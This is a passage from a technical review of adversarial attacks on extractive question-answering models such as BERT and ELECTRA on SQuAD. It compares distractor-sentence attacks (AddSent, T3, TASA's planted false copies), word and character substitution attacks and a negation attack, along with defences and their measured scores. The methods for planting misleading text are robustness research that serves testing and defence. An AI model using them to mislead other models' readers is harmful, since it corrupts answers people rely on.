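Replacing vectors without the penalty raised BERT-base's AddSent score by only 0.1 points, so exposure to similar words was not enough to make BERT resist distractors.

The defence might also make BERT less likely to distinguish "ABC" from "NBC", because it teaches the model to treat a word's nearest neighbours alike. Those neighbours can include antonyms and other names as well as synonyms. AddSent itself picks replacement names from near neighbours, and BERT's score on it still rose, but Xu and colleagues did not test undersensitivity, where this problem would be easiest to see.

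### Reranking answers by shared names

Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, left BERT unchanged and added a simple rule for choosing among its answers. For each of BERT's ten best spans, the rule counts how many words from the names in the question also appear in the names in the span's sentence. It chooses the span with the highest count and uses BERT's ranking to break ties.

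In Jia and Liang's example, the question asks which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, and the distractor is about an NBC division of Central Park. The distractor shares no name with the question, so it scores 0. An answer sentence that mentions ABC scores 1, so reranking selects its span even if BERT ranked "Central Park" higher.

| Passages | BERT's F1 | With reranking |
|---|---|---|
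| Unedited | 89.4 | 80.2 |
| AddSent | 40.9 | 61.2 |
| AddOneSent | 54.6 | 71.3 |

The score of 40.9 is lower than other AddSent scores for BERT because it covers only the 787 questions, out of 1,000, whose passages received a distractor. Including the other 213 at BERT's usual score of 89.4 gives an average of 0.787 × 40.9 + 0.213 × 89.4, or about 51, which is close to the 52.6 that Wang and colleagues found.

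This simple rule works because it checks for the question's names, which AddSent's distractors normally lack. It can succeed only if the right answer is among BERT's ten highest-ranked answers, so in many of these cases BERT had found the answer but ranked it too low. BERT seems to give names too little weight, even when they distinguish two similar sentences, which is consistent with Cao and colleagues' deletion test.

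But an attacker who knew the rule could keep "ABC" in the distractor and change only "domestic" to "foreign". Majumder and colleagues also treat their result as a warning about the test sets. Their rule easily beat QAInfoMax, a more complex defence that scored 41.8 on the same AddSent passages, so a defence may score high on AddSent only because it has learned a similar shortcut.

The reranking rule also lowers F1 by 9.2 points on unedited passages. For example, one question asks how long the fighting lasted in the Seven Years' War. The gold answer is "six years", but the rule prefers a sentence that names the war and returns "Seven". Reranking raises F1 by 20.3 points on AddSent passages, so it improves the average score only if more than about 31% of passages contain an AddSent distractor (9.2 / (9.2 + 20.3)).

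The rule also wouldn't prevent undersensitivity. In Welbl and colleagues' altered question about Fort Caroline, the name Robert Oppenheimer would add nothing to any sentence's count, so the rule would give no grounds for rejecting BERT's original answer.

### What BERT learns from unanswerable questions

Tran and colleagues found that BERT remained vulnerable to distractors even when trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions that resemble the passage and might teach the model to be more careful. They tested versions trained on SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 on answerable questions with a distractor like AddOneSent's. F1 fell from 88.4 to 63.8 for the SQuAD 1.1 version and from 78.4 to 55.2 for the SQuAD 2.0 version.

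The two drops are similar, but the mistakes differ. In the next table, an answer counts as right if its F1 is above 50%.

| Result with a distractor | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 60.4% | 53.2% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 28.7% | 10.9% |
| Changed from right to "unanswerable" | | 14.7% |
| Was already wrong or "unanswerable" | 10.9% | 21.3% |

BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave a new wrong answer much less often. In many cases it apparently detected that the distractor didn't answer the question, but it then predicted that the question had no answer instead of selecting the answer from the right sentence.

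Tran and colleagues next made this version always choose a span. It scored 88.5 F1 without an attack and 69.6 under attack, where it beat the SQuAD 1.1 version by 5.8 points. They call this "hidden robustness". It also appeared on five other datasets, where BERT lost an average of 11.0 points instead of 15.5.

They suggest that the right answer is often just behind "unanswerable" in the model's ranking. Their figures only partly support this. On the 871 questions where BERT switched from a right answer to "unanswerable", its best spans scored 42.5 F1, compared with 46.1 for the SQuAD 1.1 version's answers. The best spans' overall advantage must therefore come from the other questions, where it averages about 7.4 points. BERT had wrongly marked some of those unanswerable even without a distractor.

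Forcing the model to always choose a span also makes sense only if users know that every question has an answer, and a model that can decline is useful mainly when they don't know that.

### The negation attack

Tran and colleagues suspected that BERT finds the sentence most similar to the question and answers "unanswerable" if that sentence contradicts the question, without checking the rest of the passage. To test this, they built an attack that adds an obvious contradiction. It turns the question into a statement with a fake answer and puts "not" before an adjective.

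One question asks what choice is "typically left independent", and the answer is "encoding". The added sentence says that "base64 choice is typically left not independent", which gives no reason to reject "encoding".

The attack lowered the F1 of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 from 84.8 to 24.2. The results for BERT and RoBERTa may have been swapped, since each model's scores without an attack are close to the other model's scores in the earlier test. If so, BERT's F1 still fell by 57 points, from 78.1 to 21.0.

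In the results labelled BERT, the model's response changed from a right answer to "unanswerable" on 45.4% of all questions and from a right answer to a wrong one on another 17.7%. The explanation predicts only the first change. The added sentence keeps the question's names, so Majumder and colleagues' reranking rule would probably favour it.

The kind of unanswerable question used in training affects how vulnerable BERT is to attack. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2024) compares training on SQuAD 2.0 with training on SQuAD AGent, which has the same answerable questions. People wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to resemble the passage, whereas an automatic process made AGent's by pairing existing questions with other passages that don't answer them. The negation attack lowered BERT's score by 51.3 points after training on SQuAD 2.0 and by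 39.2 after training on AGent. Questions written to resemble the passage may therefore encourage BERT to decline too readily, but they can't be the only cause.

Tran and Kretchmar propose another cause. Because these datasets give each question at most one answer, a model can learn to settle on one promising place in the passage and ignore the rest. They added a second, artificial answer to about 20% of SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions and changed the loss for unanswerable ones. The table gives BERT's F1 on answerable questions.

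| Training | No attack | AddOneSent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.8 | 52.2 | 27.5 |
| New loss | 76.4 | 49.6 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 73.7 | 64.0 | 49.5 |

The new loss alone didn't help against either attack, so the improvement depends on the second answers. Adding them raised BERT's score by 14.4 points under AddOneSent and 23.2 under negation, compared with the new loss alone. The improvement on both attacks suggests that part of the weakness comes from a tendency BERT learns from its training data. But both attacks add a sentence, so the result doesn't show whether second answers would help BERT recognise a reworded answer sentence.

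### An ELECTRA result that may come from overlapping data

In a university course project from January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report a much larger improvement. They trained ELECTRA-base on a mixture of ordinary SQuAD and AddSent examples, and its AddSent EM rose from 68.90 to 88.43. Adding a loss designed to separate similar names and dates raised it to 89.89.

For each answer that is a name, date or similar item, the added loss finds up to five others of the same type in the passage. It is

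−log [exp(S) / (exp(S) + Σ exp(Sᵢ))],

where S is the total start and end score of the right answer and Sᵢ is the total for each rival. If "Prague" scores 7.8 and its only rival, "Gospić", scores 7.0, the loss is about 0.37. Increasing the lead from 0.8 to 3 reduces it to about 0.05. The loss therefore directly rewards a larger gap between the right answer and similar wrong ones.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh describe training on 10,570 SQuAD examples, the exact size of the SQuAD 1.1 development set. The training set has 87,599. They also test on the development set and don't explain how they kept training and test questions apart, so the model may have been tested on questions it was trained on.

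The scores on unedited passages make an overlap more likely. ELECTRA-base scored 85.46 EM after ordinary training on SQuAD, but 89.97 after training on the mixture and 90.73 with the added loss. The later training seems to have started from the general-purpose ELECTRA-base, not from the SQuAD model. If so, training on about an eighth as many SQuAD examples produced a better model than training on the full set. The simplest explanation is that the mixture included the test questions and their answers.

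An overlap would also raise the AddSent scores, because AddSent's questions and passages come from the same development set. The model would already have learned the right answers from the passages without distractors.

They seem to have set aside half of the AddSent examples for testing. The full set has 3,560 examples, they started with 1,779 for training, and every AddSent score they report for a retrained model corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 1,780. But the 3,560 examples come from only 1,000 questions, most of which appear in several versions. If a question has four versions and each is randomly assigned to a half, a version in the test half has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of having at least one other version in training.

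One result seems to be evidence against overlap between the training data and the test questions. ELECTRA-small, which has about an eighth as many parameters, fell from 78.16 to 62.85 EM on unedited SQuAD after training on a mixture. This drop would be surprising if the model had seen the test questions, although a small model may not learn its training answers well in three passes. The overlap is therefore likely but not certain.

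The benefit of the added loss is uncertain too. The rise from 88.43 to 89.89 is only 26 more correct answers out of 1,780, so a different training run might reverse it.

Even without an overlap, the study couldn't show that ELECTRA had learned to match questions to passages better, because it tested only AddSent. A large gain on AddSent may not carry over to other attacks, as with BERT and AddSentDiverse. A useful repeat of the study would train ELECTRA only on questions from SQuAD's training set, then test it on AddSent, TASA and reworded questions.

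## How span edits compare with added sentences

Cao and colleagues ran TASA, T3 and TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, on one BERT-base model trained on SQuAD 1.1, and tested the same model on AddSent's existing passages. Using one model makes it easier to compare the effects on BERT of editing the existing text and adding a sentence. The scores in the papers that introduced AddSent, T3 and TASA can't be used for this comparison because those papers tested different models. QA-Attack's scores can't be used either, because its EM and F1 contradict each other.

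### Four attacks on one BERT model

| Attack | What it does | Passages | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10,570 | 80.91 | 88.23 |
| T3 | Adds a sentence | 9,622 | 71.63 | 78.86 |
| TextFooler | Replaces words | 7,919 | 67.18 | 78.18 |
| AddSent | Adds a sentence | 3,560 | 57.78 | 64.58 |
| TASA | Replaces words and adds a sentence | 9,559 | 40.06 | 50.87 |

TextFooler, the only one of the four attacks that just replaces words, lowered BERT's EM by 14 points. This was more than T3 (9 points) but less than AddSent (23 points), the two attacks that just add a sentence.

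These three attacks may not be the best of their kind. TextFooler targets text classifiers, so Cao and colleagues had to adapt it to question answering. T3's original search uses BERT's weights, but here it ran without access to them. AddSent's score here averages over all versions of each passage instead of taking the worst one, which probably explains why the attack looks weaker than it did in Wang and colleagues' test.

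Whether TextFooler or T3 lowers EM more also depends on the model and the dataset. On SQuAD, TextFooler lowered BiDAF's EM more than T3 did (to 42.65, against 52.74), but lowered SpanBERT's less (to 80.00, against 76.76). With BERT, TextFooler lowered EM more on SQuAD and Natural Questions, while T3 lowered it more on NewsQA and HotpotQA, and very slightly more on TriviaQA.

TextFooler can waste its edits on text that doesn't contain the answer. In the passage about Tesla's father, it replaced a dozen words, turning "moment" into the Spanish "tiempo" and "illness" into "malady", but didn't change the bracketed remark that contains the answer. BERT still answered "enter the priesthood". Its answer also stayed the same when T3 added "Our our father our want father to us entering of ordained." to the passage.

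### TASA's two edits measured separately

TASA rewords the answer sentence and adds a false copy of it. Cao and colleagues also ran the attack with each edit alone. BERT's EM was 54.13 with only the rewording and 59.63 with only the false copy, so the rewording, which is the span edit, did more damage by that measure.

But the two scores cover different passages. TASA could reword 5,646 passages and add a false copy to 8,709. These counts include every passage that could be edited, not only successful attacks, since BERT still answered more than half of them correctly. The breakdown of the full attack confirms this, because the passages with both edits and those with only the false copy total 8,709.

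To compare the edits over the whole development set, assume that BERT would score its usual 80.91 EM on the questions each attack left out. The estimate for the rewording is then

(5,646 × 54.13 + 4,924 × 80.91) / 10,570 ≈ 66.6,

and the same calculation for the false copy gives 63.4. The order has reversed, because the false copy does less damage per passage but reaches many more passages.

This result depends on the assumption about how BERT would score on the questions that the rewording leaves out. Those questions share no keyword with the answer sentence, so they may be harder than average for a model that relies on keywords. If BERT scored below about 70 EM on them, the rewording would again be the stronger attack.

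A third comparison avoids the problem by using only the roughly 4,800 passages that allow both edits. Cao and colleagues don't report each edit's score on that group, but it can be calculated from their other figures. For the rewording, we subtract the correct answers on the passages that allow only a rewording (about 851 passages, at 51.06 EM) from the correct answers on all 5,646 that allow one. For the false copy, we do the same with the roughly 3,910 passages that allow only a copy (58.86 EM).

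| Edit | EM on its own passages | Estimated EM on all 10,570 questions | EM where both edits are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 54.13 | 66.6 | about 54.7 |
| False copy | 59.63 | 63.4 | about 60.3 |
| Both | 40.06 | 44.0 | 22.75 |

On the same passages, the rewording lowers BERT's scores somewhat more than the false copy does. The difference of 5 or 6 points is small next to the effect of combining the two. If BERT's original EM on this group was also 80.91, the rewording alone lowered it by 26 points, the false copy alone by 21, and both together by 58, which is 11 more than the sum of the separate drops.

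BERT's scoring rule can explain why combining the two edits does more damage. Suppose the gold answer has a total score of 10, the best wrong answer in the original passage has 7, and the planted answer in the false copy has 9. If the attacker only rewords the passage, lowering the gold answer to 8, it still beats the wrong answer at 7. If the attacker only adds the false copy, the gold answer wins by 10 to 9. With both edits, the planted answer wins by 9 to 8. Each edit reduces the gold answer's lead, and on many questions BERT still answers correctly after either edit alone but not after both.

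The search may also contribute, because pairing false copies with reworded passages gives TASA more combinations to choose from than either edit alone.

In long passages, the false copy seems to add little to the attack. On NewsQA, BERT scored 32.42 EM on passages with both the false copy and the rewording, and 34.23 on those with only the rewording. On SQuAD, the scores were 22.75 and 51.06. Each pair compares different questions, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the pattern fits TASA's weaker results on long passages.

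### Allowing for edits that change the answer

All these scores count BERT as wrong whenever it fails to give the gold answer, even if the attack has made the gold answer incorrect. To see how often that happens, Cao and colleagues took 150 SQuAD questions with an attacked passage from each of TextFooler, T3 and TASA. Sixty-three non-expert annotators judged whether the gold answer was true, false or impossible to determine from each passage.

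The last column of the table gives the highest EM that BERT could have on the valid passages alone.

| Attack | Gold answer still correct | EM on all attacked passages | Highest possible EM on valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 79.9% ± 4.5 | 67.18 | 84.1 |
| T3 | 85.9% ± 3.3 | 71.63 | 83.4 |
| TASA | 79.1% ± 4.7 | 40.06 | 50.6 |

Of every 1,000 TASA passages, about 791 are valid, and BERT gives the gold answer on about 401 of the 1,000. If all 401 are among the valid passages, BERT gets its highest possible score on valid passages, 50.6%, so TASA lowers its EM on them by at least 30 points. If the true share of valid passages is 74.4%, the bottom of its confidence interval, that maximum rises to 53.8%, which is still 27 points below BERT's normal score.

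For TextFooler and T3, the limit is higher than BERT's score without an attack, so on these figures alone it's possible that both attacks did harm only where they spoiled the gold answer. This is unlikely, because BERT would have to fail on nearly every invalid passage, but of the three attacks, the figures rule it out only for TASA.

The bound assumes that the 150 questions are typical of all the attacked ones, although the sample includes only questions that all three attacks could handle. It also assumes that the annotators' verdicts are correct, and the T3 result gives reason to doubt this. Annotators rejected the gold answer in 14% of T3 cases, which is odd because T3 leaves the original passage intact and mostly adds nonsense.

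Some of those rejections may be unrelated to the attacks. In the example from the annotators' instructions, the question is "When did Luther and his wife live?" and the given answer is "The Black Cloister", a building. A careful reader would reject that answer with any passage. The annotators did not judge unedited passages, so their rejection rate without attacks is unknown. If it is high, more of TASA's passages are valid than the table suggests, and the limit on BERT's EM should be lower than 50.6.

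TASA's two edits were not judged separately, so it is unclear how much of the rewording's slight advantage comes from sentences that no longer support the gold answer.

An answer preservation rate near 80% looks high compared with the results of Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They combined human ratings of individual word replacements with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the examples from four word-replacement attacks did not preserve the text's meaning.

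The two results can both be right because they measure different things. If an attack replaces six words and each replacement independently has a 60% chance of preserving the meaning, all six do so less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). But the answer to a question usually depends on only a few of a passage's words. In a passage about Levi's Stadium, for example, TextFooler changed the stadium's cost from $1.2 billion to $1.2 trillion but left its 2014 opening date intact. Keeping the correct answer unchanged is therefore easier than preserving the meaning of the whole passage, as long as the edits avoid the words that determine the answer.

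### The same edits for every model

TASA searches for the edits that do the most damage to one particular model. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language models, instead tests every model on the same edited SQuAD passages. Its AddSentDiverse test inserts a distractor, while PerturbAnswer alters the answer sentence in a way that should preserve its meaning. PerturbAnswer may change more of the sentence than a typical span-level attack, but it edits existing text and adds no competing answer.

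These are the EM scores of five of the ten models. QANet, like DrQA, is older than BERT.

| Model | Distractor added | Answer sentence altered |
|---|---|---|
| DrQA | 70.34 → 35.34 | 70.19 → 52.32 |
| QANet | 70.67 → 19.34 | 70.86 → 55.13 |
| BERT | 79.25 → 27.93 | 79.30 → 62.48 |
| XLNet | 81.37 → 32.12 | 81.30 → 67.15 |
| ALBERT-V2 | 84.70 → 35.87 | 84.63 → 68.80 |

The distractor lowered every model's score far more than the altered answer sentence did. BERT lost 51 points to the distractor and 17 to the altered sentence, whereas TASA's two edits had nearly equal effects.

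Part of the gap may come from distractors that contradict the gold answer. AddSent relied on people to remove such sentences. *TextFlint*'s human raters scored the edited texts for plausibility and grammar, but not for whether the gold answer was still correct. The 51-point loss can't be corrected the way TASA's can without an answer preservation rate.

All ten models lost between 14 and 18 points when the answer sentence was altered, so the models that were best before the edit were generally still the best after it. When a distractor sentence was added instead, the losses ranged from 35 to 54 points, and DrQA, which was 9 points worse than BERT on ordinary passages, finished 7 points ahead of it. The two tests rank the models differently, which suggests that resisting a false sentence and recognising a reworded true one are partly separate abilities.

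### Characters, words and whole sentences

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, compared edits of different sizes, none of which adds a sentence. The character edit replaces 25% of a passage's characters with others that look identical, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The word edit replaces 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe. The sentence edit paraphrases whole sentences with a translation model.

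They also varied how much of the training data contained the same kind of edit. The table shows how many SQuAD questions BERT-large got wrong. When both the training and test passages were unchanged, it got 1,732 wrong.

| Edit in the test passages | Trained on unedited passages | Half of training edited | All of training edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 4,028 | 1,931 | 1,856 |
| Words | 2,981 | 2,858 | 2,941 |
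| Sentences | 1,766 | 1,951 | 1,966 |

Paraphrasing whole sentences caused only 34 extra errors, but the procedure never paraphrased the sentence containing the gold answer, in order to protect that answer. The word edit could change everything in that sentence except the answer. The small number of errors therefore doesn't show that BERT handles paraphrase well. It may only mean that changes elsewhere in a passage rarely matter, which fits the evidence from Wikipedia's revision histories.

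A second paraphrasing test did target important words. The paraphrasing model rewrote the text without the five words whose removal hurt BERT's prediction most. On 1,000 questions, F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55.

Some of that loss may be unfair too. One question asks who led the Broncos with 105 receptions, and the answer is Demaryius Thomas. The paraphrase calls him a "veteran earman" and omits the 105 receptions that the question asks about. BERT switched its answer to his teammate Emmanuel Sanders.

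Training removed up to 95% of the extra errors from character edits, but at most 10% of those from word edits. A lookalike character always stands for the same original letter, so a model can learn to treat it as that letter. A replaced word may be impossible to recover, as when "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". Two annotators found that word edits preserved the meaning of only 65% of 100 sampled passages, compared with 83% for paraphrases.

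### Word edits vary as much as the two kinds do

*RobustQA* (Boreshban, Mirbostani and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit that adapts attacks on text classifiers to question answering, and tests six of them on BERT-large with the first 1,000 questions of SQuAD's development set. All six edit the question and none adds a sentence, so the tests show how much attacks of the same kind can differ but don't directly compare the two kinds.

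BERT's EM without an attack was 57.1. The queries are the average number per question.

| Attack | Method | EM | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonyms from word vectors | 46.2 | 15% | 86 |
| PWWS | Synonyms from a lexical database | 39.4 | 16% | 61 |
| DeepWordBug | Changed characters | 31.6 | 37% | 15 |
| Sememe PSO | Word swaps chosen by a swarm search | 23.5 | 19% | 106 |
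| Genetic | Word swaps chosen by a genetic algorithm | 17.7 | 22% | 1,715 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Replacements suggested by BERT | 12.5 | 32% | 91 |

The losses range from 11 to 45 points, a wider spread than among T3, TextFooler and AddSent in Cao and colleagues' test. TextFooler is the weakest of the six, so using it to represent word replacement may make the whole approach look weaker than it is.

The stronger attacks may succeed partly because they change the meaning of the question. BERT-ATTACK changed about a third of the words. Sememe PSO turned "What high maintenance part did Tesla's AC motor not require?" into "what in maintenance percentage did tesla's ac motor not call?", which has no clear answer. Boreshban and colleagues measured similarity automatically and did not ask people whether the gold answers were still correct.

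The starting EM of 57.1 is also suspiciously low. Gan and Ng's BERT, which was probably the same size, scored 84.02 on the full development set. The first 1,000 questions may be harder than the rest, but a gap of 27 points suggests a problem in how the toolkit runs or scores the model. The ranking of the attacks is probably more reliable than the scores.

### A weak hold on the right answer, or a pull towards a wrong one

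A span edit to the answer sentence mostly works by lowering the gold answer's score, so it tests how firmly BERT connects the question to that sentence. An added distractor sentence mostly works by introducing a wrong answer that scores highly, which tests how easily a similar sentence can outscore the correct one.

The effects of span edits and added sentences can overlap. Because of self-attention, an added sentence can change the gold answer's score, and rewording the answer sentence can raise the score of a span elsewhere.

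The tests by Cao and colleagues and in *TextFlint* measured BERT's losses in both EM and F1. Comparing the two losses gives some idea of what kind of mistake each attack causes, because F1 falls less than EM when BERT keeps part of the right answer.

| Edit | EM lost | F1 lost |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| TASA's rewording only | 26.8 | 20.6 |
| PerturbAnswer | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| T3 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
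| AddSent | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AddSentDiverse | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| TASA's false copy only | 21.3 | 17.3 |

For the three edits to existing text, the drop in F1 was 70% to 77% as large as the drop in EM. For three of the four added sentences, F1 dropped at least as much as EM. The exception was TASA's false copy, perhaps because its planted answers can keep small words from the gold answer and so get partial credit under F1.

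EM overstates some of the damage from span edits. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the British parliament heard a claim that a satellite TV subscription was "often damaging", and those two words were the correct answer. After TextFooler's edits, BERT answered only "damaging". That scores 0 on EM and 0.67 on F1, but BERT had clearly found the right place in the passage.

A distractor also makes a failure easier to interpret. If BERT copies its answer from the added sentence, that sentence evidently caused the error. After a span edit, the wrong answer comes from text already in the passage, so the cause can be unclear. When TextFooler changed "billion" to "trillion" in the stadium passage, BERT answered "May 21, 2013", the date of a meeting in another sentence. "Trillion" has nothing to do with when the stadium opened. It isn't even clear that the edit caused the mistake, because Cao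 and colleagues don't print BERT's answer for the original passage.

A model can learn to spot an added distractor sentence without understanding it. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), which introduced AddSentDiverse, retrained a pre-BERT model on passages with the distractor always at the start, always in the middle, always at the end, or in a random place. Models trained with a fixed position did well mainly on test passages that had the distractor in a similar position, so they had partly learned to ignore that part of the passage. A model can't ignore a reworded answer sentence in the same way, because the sentence still contains the answer.

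### Fluency and cost

Cao and colleagues used three measures of how natural the attacked passages were. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), grammar errors per 100 tokens, and the average rank annotators gave each version (1 is the best of three).

| Attack | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.25 | 2.39 | |
| AddSent | 33.98 | 2.47 | |
| TASA | 41.15 | 2.98 | 1.83 |
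| T3 | 44.45 | 3.48 | 2.64 |
| TextFooler | 44.84 | 2.95 | 1.52 |

Attacks that add sentences produce both the most and the least natural text. AddSent's passages are almost as fluent as the originals because people corrected them, while annotators usually ranked T3's last. T3 still has nearly the same perplexity as TextFooler because perplexity is averaged over the whole passage. T3's unnatural text is all in one sentence, where a reader can hardly overlook it.

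In TASA, passages with only the false copy have a perplexity of 35.89, compared with 53.39 for passages with only the rewording. The copy keeps the grammar of a real sentence, while each synonym has to fit a sentence written for another word. Some of the gap may come from differences between the passages in the two groups.

AddOneSent doesn't query the model at all, but someone has to write or check its sentences. Automatic attacks avoid this manual work but need to query the model. On SQuAD, TASA was faster than TextFooler and T3, and it needed fewer queries than TextFooler because it ranks only keywords. More queries don't guarantee a stronger attack. In Boreshban and colleagues' test, the genetic algorithm used 19 times as many queries as BERT-ATTACK and did less damage.
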